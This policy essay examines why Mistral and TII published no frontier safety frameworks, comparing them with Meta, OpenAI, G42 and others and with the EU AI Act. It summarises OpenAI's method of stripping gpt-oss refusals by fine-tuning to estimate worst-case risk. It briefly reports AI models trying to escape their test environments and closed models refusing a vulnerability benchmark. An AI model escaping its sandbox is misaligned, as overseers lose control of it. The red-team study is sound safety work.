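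Meta's framework starts from catastrophes the company wants to prevent, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. For each one, Meta (2025) describes threat scenarios, which are ways an attacker might use a model to cause the catastrophe. In one scenario, a model breaks into a fully patched and well-defended corporate network without human help. In another, a small group of people with low or moderate skills learns enough to carry out complex chemical and biological work. Meta then assigns the model a risk level.

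| Risk level | Effect of the model | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help towards a threat scenario | Release |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to carry out a scenario | No release; access for a core research team while Meta reduces the risk |
| Critical | A scenario becomes possible that would not occur without this model, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development; access for a small number of experts |

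The "high" level matters most for open weights because it rules out any external release, and it applies before a model is dangerous enough for Meta to stop developing it. Meta also designs its tests around the kind of release it has planned, and tries to account for the tools an attacker could add to a model and the attacker's money and access to equipment. In the same document, Meta says it intends to keep releasing models openly, so it evidently saw no contradiction between open weights and a threshold that rules out release.

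Meta's framework is not especially strict. It sets no numerical test for "significant" help, because Meta says the science of evaluation is not yet good enough, and it leaves the final judgement to senior managers. A model reaches the critical level only if a scenario could not happen without it, which would be hard to show once several companies had models of similar ability. Some of the listed safeguards, such as filtering misuse and blocking certain countries, only work while Meta controls access. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed the admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticised Meta for covering only deliberate misuse and ignoring what increasingly autonomous systems might do by themselves. These weaknesses help to show how much freedom an open developer such as Mistral had to write a framework it could accept.

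Meta has since moved away from releasing everything. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Meta planned to keep some of its largest new models proprietary, and that Alibaba had recently done the same with its most powerful models. Axios interprets Meta's move as an attempt to protect a competitive advantage and does not attribute it to the framework. Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026.

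Open release could still have discouraged Mistral and TII from publishing frameworks. A company that sells access to a hosted model can respond to a worrying test result by adding a filter and continuing to sell access. An open developer whose model reaches the same threshold may have to withhold the weights, breaking with the policy that its customers and supporters value most. For TII, a published threshold would also have put a condition on its public commitment to open-source its language models. This motive is plausible but inferred, as neither organisation has given it as a reason. It would also be an uncomfortable reason to give, because both had already accepted such a condition when they signed in Seoul.

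### How OpenAI tested an open model

Six months after the Paris summit, OpenAI showed in some detail how a developer can apply a framework to an open release. The release was gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But an attacker could remove the model's refusals before using it, so OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes.

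They imagined a technically skilled adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology by training it to use a web browser, answer biology questions, and find errors they had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

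The training greatly improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology benchmarks, and beat it by one point on the other. The two were about equal on outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The modified model was still much worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

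The cyber training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them.

OpenAI also examined how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. It was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing on the SecureBio tests. On most evaluations, though, another open model was at or near the level of the version OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI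 published the weights.

The study has limits, and one is that OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might elicit more capability from the model. Most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The results are for a model from August 2025, so they don't show that the much more capable models available now are safe.

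Wallace and colleagues raise a further problem with comparing each release to the previous ones. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than what is already public, each could truthfully answer no, and a long series of small steps could still bring open models to a level of danger that no one would have accepted at the start. Avoiding this requires a fixed limit, which the thresholds in a framework are meant to provide.

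Mistral and TII could not have copied this study in time for Paris, and repeating all of it takes advanced training methods and a lot of computing power. But a smaller developer could easily do the first step, removing a model's refusals before testing it. Researchers had shown long before 2025 that ordinary fine-tuning could do this. By the time Mistral released Large 3, in December 2025, it also had OpenAI's published example to follow.

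### Safeguards that survive modification

Open developers may eventually have options besides releasing or withholding a model. Refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping it out from the start. They trained models of about seven billion parameters, the size of Mistral's first model, on text filtered to different degrees, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered text. If a model has never learned the relevant biology, a small amount of fine-tuning cannot restore it, and an attacker must teach the model the subject.

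Casper and colleagues describe filtering as one of the more promising approaches for open weights, though the survey's two lead authors also worked on *Deep Ignorance*. That paper's filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear loss of biological ability. Halving a dataset leaves a great deal to learn from, so the two results may well be compatible. Filtering looks less suitable for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

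### Mistral Large 4

An open developer can also test a model after finishing it and before publishing its weights, as Mistral is doing with its newest model. In October 2026 the company opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on its own platform and planned to release the weights later that month. Until then, cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities are testing it, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions* reports that these testers receive a version with fewer safety restrictions. This is sensible for an open model, since malicious users will also try to remove the restrictions.

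Mistral has a serious argument for releasing a model with strong cyber skills. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and Mistral says the filters in closed models block this work. In ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, the company claims that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, while leading closed models scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. But attackers can use the same ability once the weights are out. Mistral's vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, also said the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He described this as expected and said the company had prevented it.

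A company with fewer than a hundred employees might have struggled to organise such tests in 2024, and Mistral has far more money and staff now. Still, the procedure contains much of what a framework for an open developer would describe. Its main gap is a threshold for keeping the weights private. Mistral announced 27 October as the release date while the tests were still under way, and none of the three press accounts mentions a result that would make it withhold them.

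## Distance from the frontier as a reason

A developer whose models are well behind the best might reasonably think it has no severe risks to manage yet. Mistral and TII would have had nothing to assess in February 2025 under a strict reading of the Seoul definition of frontier AI.

The promise to publish applied to every signatory, whatever its current model could do, and both organisations knew roughly how far they were from the frontier when they signed. TII released Falcon 2, a model with 11 billion parameters, in the same month as the Seoul summit, when several competitors had models many times larger. If Falcon 2 was too weak for the commitments to apply to TII, they did not apply when TII signed them, and it is unclear what TII thought it was promising.

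Neither organisation is known to have made this argument, which is inferred from the wording of the commitments. It would be awkward for Mistral, which has presented itself as a frontier company from the start. In July 2024, two months after Seoul, Mistral claimed that its new flagship, Mistral Large 2, wrote code about as well as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which were then among the leading models. This comes close to claiming that Large 2 met the Seoul definition. TII could have made the argument more easily, because it advertised Falcon 3, its newest family at the time of the Paris summit, as small models that run on a laptop.

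The argument is also weak because the leading developers were themselves below their most serious thresholds in February 2025. METR notes that OpenAI rated o1-preview a "medium" biological risk and judged its research tool, deep research, to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological weapons, before any safeguards. OpenAI's strict deployment rules began at "High". If having no model above a threshold were a good reason to publish nothing, OpenAI could have used it too.

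The same evidence also suggests that the lack of frameworks at Mistral and TII was unlikely to put anyone at risk from their models at the time. If the strongest models were only approaching the danger level, these much weaker ones were very probably below it.

### Training compute

Training compute gives a rough idea of how far behind the two developers were. For ordinary language models, researchers estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

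TII's largest model at the time was Falcon 180B, from September 2023, which has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

TII's hardware figures are consistent with the estimate. TII reported using about seven million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, each of which can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed the chips would have done 7.9 × 10^24 operations, so the estimate implies that TII got 48% of their maximum, which is normal for a well-run training project.

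Falcon 3, released in December 2024, was a much smaller project. TII trained a model with seven billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. It then made a ten-billion-parameter version by duplicating some of the layers and training on two trillion more tokens, which took another 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The total of 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP is less than a fifth of the compute used for Falcon 180B. So TII was moving away from the frontier, at least in scale, while it was supposed to be writing a framework.

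Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is ten times the compute used to train Falcon 180B and more than fifty times the compute used for Falcon 3.

Mistral was much closer to the frontier than TII. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI models, estimates that Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The estimate is quite uncertain because Mistral did not disclose how many tokens it used, so Epoch relied on indirect evidence such as the model's test scores and the computing cluster Mistral may have used. For a model with 123 billion parameters, the estimate would imply about 29 trillion tokens, nearly twice the 15.6 trillion Meta used for Llama. With Llama's token count, Large 2 would have needed only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and with fewer than 13.6 trillion tokens it would have stayed under 10^25, the level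 at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Even 1.2 × 10^25 is about three times the figure for Falcon 180B, the largest model TII had trained.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, however. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so the smaller number goes into the formula. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Falcon 180B. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 was close to the frontier when it appeared the following month. A developer with TII's 2023 compute budget could therefore have come near the frontier by the Paris summit if it had DeepSeek's methods and data.

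### Test scores

MMLU, a standard test in early 2025, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. The scores below are developers' published figures, rounded to the nearest point.

| Model | Released | MMLU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 92% | Not published |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 91% | 3.3 × 10^24 for V3, its base |
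| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 87% | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86% | About 2.1 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 84% | About 2.1 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) |
| Falcon 3 10B | December 2024 | 73% | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 70% | Not published |

Mistral's flagship scored slightly below GPT-4, which was almost two years old by the summit. TII's newest model scored much closer to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Differences of a point or two mean little, because developers ran the test in different ways.

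MMLU probably makes Mistral look closer to the leaders than it was, because the best models already answered most of its questions correctly. On GPQA Diamond, a harder test of graduate-level science, R1 scored about 72% and GPT-4o about 50%, although the two are only a few points apart on MMLU. R1 did better because, like o1, it works through a problem at length before answering. Mistral had no reasoning model of this kind until June 2025.

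Mistral was behind the frontier in February 2025, but it had been fairly close the previous summer and could have expected to come close again. TII was a long way behind and was not obviously trying to catch up. Distance from the frontier therefore explains TII's lack of a framework better than Mistral's, if it explains either.

### Naver, Cohere and G42

Three other signatories were also well behind the frontier but published frameworks by the Paris summit. Cohere's Command R+ scored about 76% on MMLU, eight points below Mistral Large 2. Naver of South Korea developed its HyperCLOVA X models mainly for Korean users. G42 trained its largest from-scratch Jais model, which has 30 billion parameters, on at most 1.6 trillion tokens of Arabic, English and code. That comes to about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the figure for Falcon 3.

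Their frameworks differ a great deal in substance. METR checks published frameworks for nine common elements:

| Element | Naver | Cohere | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | No | No | Yes |
| Security for model weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | No | No | Yes |
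| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Timing or frequency of tests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process for updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |

G42's policy has all nine elements in METR's comparison of twelve companies. The only others with all nine are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which are all far bigger AI developers. G42's biological threshold covers a model that would enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or help design biological weapons much more harmful than existing ones.

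G42 also found a practical way to handle models far below this level. It presumes that a model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that testing has clearly placed below that threshold. TII could have applied this rule to Falcon 3 without running its own dangerous-capability tests, because OpenAI had already tested GPT-4o and rated its biological risk as low, and Falcon 3 was much weaker on general benchmarks. The rule could miss a model with mediocre general scores that was specially trained in biology, but it would have been a reasonable start for TII.

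Naver published its framework in June 2024, less than a month after signing. It covers misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, and the danger that people lose control of an AI system. Naver promised to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, and sooner if their capabilities jumped. For a company that is behind the frontier but improving, a schedule like this is more useful than a detailed list of safeguards, because it commits the company to checking regularly whether it is catching up.

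Cohere took the least demanding approach. It sells mainly to businesses, and its framework concentrates on harms that could affect them. METR finds only four of the nine elements in it. The framework sets no thresholds, so it arguably falls short of what Cohere promised in Seoul. Mistral also sells mainly to businesses and could have written something similar.

The three companies' frameworks show that a developer behind the frontier could still have something to write, even though the sample is small and G42 had a separate incentive to publish because it depended on American technology. At most, their distance from the frontier made Mistral and TII feel less urgency.

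### Mistral Large 4

Mistral's position has changed since then. Mistral Large 3, its flagship from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Mistral Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, followed as a preview on 6 October 2026. Mistral gives its size as one trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, and trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. (Some accounts give 52 billion active parameters, which includes the layers that convert text into numbers and back.)

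Its training compute was probably around 10^25 FLOP, but could have been higher or lower. If each chip ran at 40% of its maximum of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, the cluster would have passed 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and training a flagship model often takes longer. But by the formula, a model with 49 billion active parameters needs 34 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, which is at the high end of the token counts developers have disclosed.

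The model is still behind the leaders overall. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gave the preview 38 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. After the preview, Mistral trained the model for about three more weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the improved version scores 26 on a newer edition of the index and ranks tenth of 23 models. The lower score doesn't mean the model got worse, because the newer edition uses a different scale.

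Mistral's announcement was more flattering, describing the preview as significantly better than any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. As Maier points out, this comparison leaves out the strongest open models, which are Chinese. Mistral acknowledges in its model card that the Chinese models are ahead, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Cybernews reports that Mistral had also begun selling access to other companies' models in August, starting with one from Z.ai in Beijing. This may just have been meant to give customers more choice, but a company with a leading model would have had less need to do it.

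Mistral's published coding results put Large 4 ahead of the Chinese open models it was compared with but clearly behind Claude Opus 5.5. Mistral reports that the finished model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming tasks from a command line. That was up from 28% for the preview and just ahead of the best Chinese open model in Mistral's chart. In blind comparisons, human graders preferred Large 4's code to that of three Chinese open models, but they preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5's only 22% of the time.

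### The cybersecurity claims

Mistral claims to be nearest to the frontier in cybersecurity, one of the severe risks that most frameworks cover. It said the preview ranked among the top five models in the world on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, which measures how well models find and fix flaws in real software. In one of the index's tests, CyberGym-E2E, a model has to reproduce a known vulnerability in open-source software and then patch it. The preview scored 82%, which Mistral described as the highest of any model.

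Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on the same test because they refused to do it, so the ranking doesn't show that Large 4 is more skilled than either of them. Maier considers the result partly a measure of refusal policy. (ITPro attributed the near-zero scores to a different set of exercises, Cybench, but Mistral's announcement gives them for the vulnerability test.)

The results for the released model are also a little less impressive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Large 4 scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, level with the Chinese model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. She also reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 was the strongest open model for cyber defence. But in Mistral's own chart of the whole Cyber Index, Large 4 scores 51%, behind two other open models, MiMo at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%.

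Whether Large 4 ranks first or third among open models matters less to the question of the missing framework than how much help it can give someone planning a cyberattack. A stronger model that refuses, and whose developer can close his account, may be less useful to him than a slightly weaker one that he can download and modify. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use Large 4 to run automated penetration tests, in which software agents look for ways to break into the customer's own systems. An attacker can use the same skill to look for ways into other people's systems.

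Mistral can't easily claim both that its model is among the world's best in a dangerous field and that it is too far behind to need a threshold. The Seoul definition concerns general-purpose models and doesn't specify how to treat a model that is mediocre overall but near the top in such a field. A company that took the purpose of the commitments seriously would assess the model's abilities in that field separately, as G42 and Meta do.

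### Safety testing published with the weights

Mistral released the weights on 29 October, two days after the date it had first announced. The main safety figure it published with them is a refusal rate from tests it ran itself. The model refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests about cyberattacks from three public test sets, up from 95% for the preview. Among other open models, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%.

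This is useful for assessing the hosted version but tells us very little about the risk from the weights because, as Maier notes, none of the refusal figures measures what happens once someone fine-tunes the model. Measuring that would take a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Mistral had also arranged for outsiders to test a less restricted version before the release. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that testing with governments and companies helped improve the model's performance. Neither CNA nor news.at mentions findings about severe misuse, or a result that would have led Mistral to keep the weights private. The testers may have found nothing alarming, or they may have reported privately to governments, as the Seoul text allows.

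Mistral does concede that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, according to news.at, and says it has adjusted the safeguards. Maier adds that Mistral saw some misuse for cyberattacks among users of the hosted model and was changing its guardrails in response. Mistral also warns that protections on its own servers do not automatically carry over to copies that customers run themselves, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Mistral's Pierre Stock told reporters that once the model is out "it's impossible to contain access", according to CNA. He was defending open weights, but if access cannot be contained after release, the decision to release needs a rule.

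In February 2025 Mistral could have argued, with some justification, that its models were too weak to pose a severe risk. After these statements, Mistral would find it very hard to argue the same about Large 4.

### Falcon since the Paris summit

TII, by contrast, has moved to smaller models. The largest version of Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, has 34 billion parameters. TII trained it on up to 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as Falcon 180B in 2023. It scored in the low eighties on MMLU, similar to Mistral Large 2 ten months earlier. In January 2026 TII released Falcon-H1R, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters.

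These models are good for their size, and TII seems to want to get more out of small models that are cheap to run. That is a sensible choice for a research institute, and it makes a severe risk much less likely than it would be with a model like Large 4. TII may have trained something larger since January, but given the models it had released by then, it could still truthfully say that it was far from the frontier.

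Distance from the frontier is now a much weaker reason to think Mistral's models pose little danger, but it is almost as good a reason as before for TII's. It was never a strong excuse for either to publish no framework. TII's distance even made its promise easier to keep, since a rule like G42's would have spared it most of the testing.

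## Reliance on the EU AI Act as a reason

Mistral's claim in 2026 that it complies with the EU AI Act suggests another explanation for the missing framework. A European company facing binding rules on severe risks might reasonably focus on meeting them and treat a voluntary document as redundant. The main problem with this explanation is that the Act did not yet require a framework from anyone in February 2025. Some developers now have to show one to a regulator, but the public may never read it.

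### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act is a European Union law that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind that Mistral and TII make. That chapter's strictest duties apply only to developers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a Q&A from two months before the Paris summit, said that only "a handful of companies" were developing such models.

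A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The wording is almost the same as in the Seoul definition of frontier AI, but under *Article 51* of the Act, regulators also presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The count is cumulative, so it includes the reinforcement learning that Mistral added to Large 4 after the preview. The European Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops.

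The European Commission's *Article 52* requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. They may know this before training starts, because the planned size of the model and its dataset largely determine the total compute. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. If a developer doesn't report a model, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out.

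The AI Act relaxes some duties for openly released models, but only for weaker ones. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers can skip the first two if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model and the weights are public. They lose this exemption if the model has systemic risk. Mistral therefore cannot defend its lack of a safety framework by citing its open weights and the AI Act together, because the exemption does not cover the models that most need such a framework.

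Article 55 sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission summarises them as assessing and mitigating systemic risks (including through model evaluations), reporting serious incidents and ensuring adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they meet these duties, calls for a framework, but Article 55 itself does not mention one.

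### What applied by the Paris summit

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen developers make the Seoul commitments |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| November 2024 | First draft of the Code of Practice |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit; Seoul frameworks due |
| March 2025 | Third draft of the Code |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released general-purpose models |
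| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began almost six months after the Paris summit. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale by then into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This later deadline applies to Mistral Large 2, which came out in July 2024 and may have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In February 2025, Mistral therefore had no legal duty to have a framework for any model, and the Seoul promise was the only commitment that covered the period.

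Mistral also knew the law was coming when it made the promise. The EU's member states gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments. If Mistral thought the Act made a voluntary framework unnecessary, it could have said so then and declined to sign.

A better version of the argument is that Mistral was waiting for the Code. By the Paris summit, independent experts had published two drafts, and a company that wrote its framework in January 2025 might have had to rewrite it in the summer. Even the drafters were unsure of the result. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) conceded that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they wanted. They expected a final version by 2 May, but it came more than two months later.

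Waiting would have been understandable for a small company with few policy staff, but the drafts of the Code also made a framework easier to write. The third draft had signatories commit to a Safety and Security Framework describing how they would keep systemic risks at acceptable levels. The first draft had used the same term, so Mistral had a template before the deadline. It could have published a short provisional framework and revised it later, as several other companies did with theirs. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, so waiting for it can explain at most five months of delay.

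### How the two frameworks compare

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe a document that closely resembles the Seoul framework but has stricter requirements on content and weaker ones on publication.

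| | Seoul commitments | Safety and Security chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with no penalty | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties |
| Who needs a framework | Every signatory | Signatories with a model with systemic risk |
| Risks covered | "Severe risks", which the document does not define | At least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
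| Thresholds | Levels at which a risk is intolerable without mitigation | Risk tiers, the safeguards for each, and a forecast of when a model will reach the next |
| Holding a model back | No development or deployment if the developer cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Development and release go ahead only if the systemic risks are acceptable |
| Deadline | The Paris summit | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
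| Who receives it | The public, with fuller details for trusted actors such as home governments | The Commission's AI Office, without redactions |
| What the public sees | The framework, possibly without sensitive details | A summary in some cases, and nothing in others |

The Code requires much more than most of the frameworks that companies wrote for the Paris summit. Signatories must reassess their Framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market. For each model, they must also send the AI Office a separate report on the risks they found and what they did about them. Samwald and colleagues list a developer's release strategy, and how easily someone could remove a model's guardrails, among the possible sources of systemic risk. A Framework from Mistral would therefore have to explain how the company decides whether weights are safe to publish.

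The Code requires less on publication. Signatories need only publish a summarised version of their Framework "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary if all their models with systemic risk are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

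To use this exemption, a developer must compare the new model with a reference model for each systemic risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have gone through the full risk assessment with a report to the AI Office, and the developer must know it in enough detail to judge its risks. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other feature, such as weaker safeguards, that would make it more dangerous. G42 has a similar rule for weak models.

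Mistral Large 4 would probably fail this test if it counts as a model with systemic risk. Mistral knows its own older models in full detail, but Large 4 is much more capable than any it had released by July 2025, particularly in cybersecurity. A recent closed model such as Claude Opus 5.5 would be a more favorable comparison, but Mistral doesn't have access to its weights or the other details it would need. Mistral therefore probably can't use the exemption, though it could still argue that publishing a summary isn't "necessary" to assess or mitigate the risk. That phrase is open to interpretation, and the AI Office might read it differently.

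A company can therefore satisfy the Code, but not the Seoul commitments, with a document that only the Commission reads. But a company that has written a proper Framework for the AI Office has done nearly all the work needed for a Seoul framework. It would only have to remove the sensitive parts and publish the rest.

### Whether Mistral has filed a Framework

Mistral is not known to have announced giving the AI Office a Framework or notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk. Its signature on the Code doesn't show that it has done either, because the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include small French developers such as Pleias and LINAGORA, whose models are far too small for the safety chapter to affect them. The European Commission says that most relevant providers are implementing the Code and that the AI Office has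 held technical discussions with providers since August 2025, but it does not name the providers.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. If the list included a Mistral model, readers would know that the model was in this class, but the Framework could stay confidential.

Mistral's statement that it complies with the Act could be true either because it has a Framework that only the AI Office has seen, or because it had no model in the systemic-risk class when it made the statement in July 2026 and so needed no Framework. Its flagship at the time, Mistral Large 3, has 41 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is more than developers normally report. Mistral's other models could have passed the threshold,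 but the company seldom discloses enough to check.

Large 4 is a less clear case because its training compute was probably around 10^25 FLOP. If it was above that, and if the preview of 6 October 2026 counted as placing the model on the market, the Code would have required Mistral to finish a Framework by 22 September and give the AI Office access to it within five business days, by 29 September. If only the release of the weights on 29 October counted, the Framework would have been due by 15 October. Mistral may have met these deadlines without saying so, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

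### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require safeguards and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model, but this would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests for MLex on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. She reported more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

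Some of the requests were about safety and security, including how developers use outside evaluators and monitor their models after release. Others went to companies that had published no summary of their training data and had stayed out of the informal discussions with the AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission would not name the recipients or say where they were based, so it is unclear whether Mistral or TII received a request.

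By November the AI Office was analysing the replies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that it had also just sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said formal investigations could follow. How well confidential reporting works therefore depends on how well the regulator knows what to ask. Later that month, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

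None of this enforcement concerns the Seoul commitments, which the Commission has no power to enforce.

### Mistral's dealings with the law

In 2023 Mistral tried to keep rules for general-purpose models out of the AI Act, which makes it less likely that it meant the Act to take the place of a voluntary framework. Mensch argued publicly that November that the law should regulate products built with AI and not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, warned that the Act could kill the company. The same month, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models (the term then used for general-purpose models) should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators kept binding rules for the models in the final deal that December.

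This history makes the missing Seoul framework more awkward for Mistral. The three governments' proposal, which suited the company, depended on developers keeping promises they wrote themselves. Six months later, in Seoul, Mistral made roughly this kind of promise, then broke it by publishing no framework by the Paris summit.

Mistral's tone towards the Act had softened by 2025, when Mensch described its rules as workable. But he also signed an open letter that July, together with the heads of Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies, asking the Commission to stop the clock on the Act for two years. The request covered the duties for general-purpose models, which were a month away. Had the Commission agreed, those duties would have started in August 2027, two and a half years after the Paris summit. (The EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the duties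 for general-purpose models began on time.)

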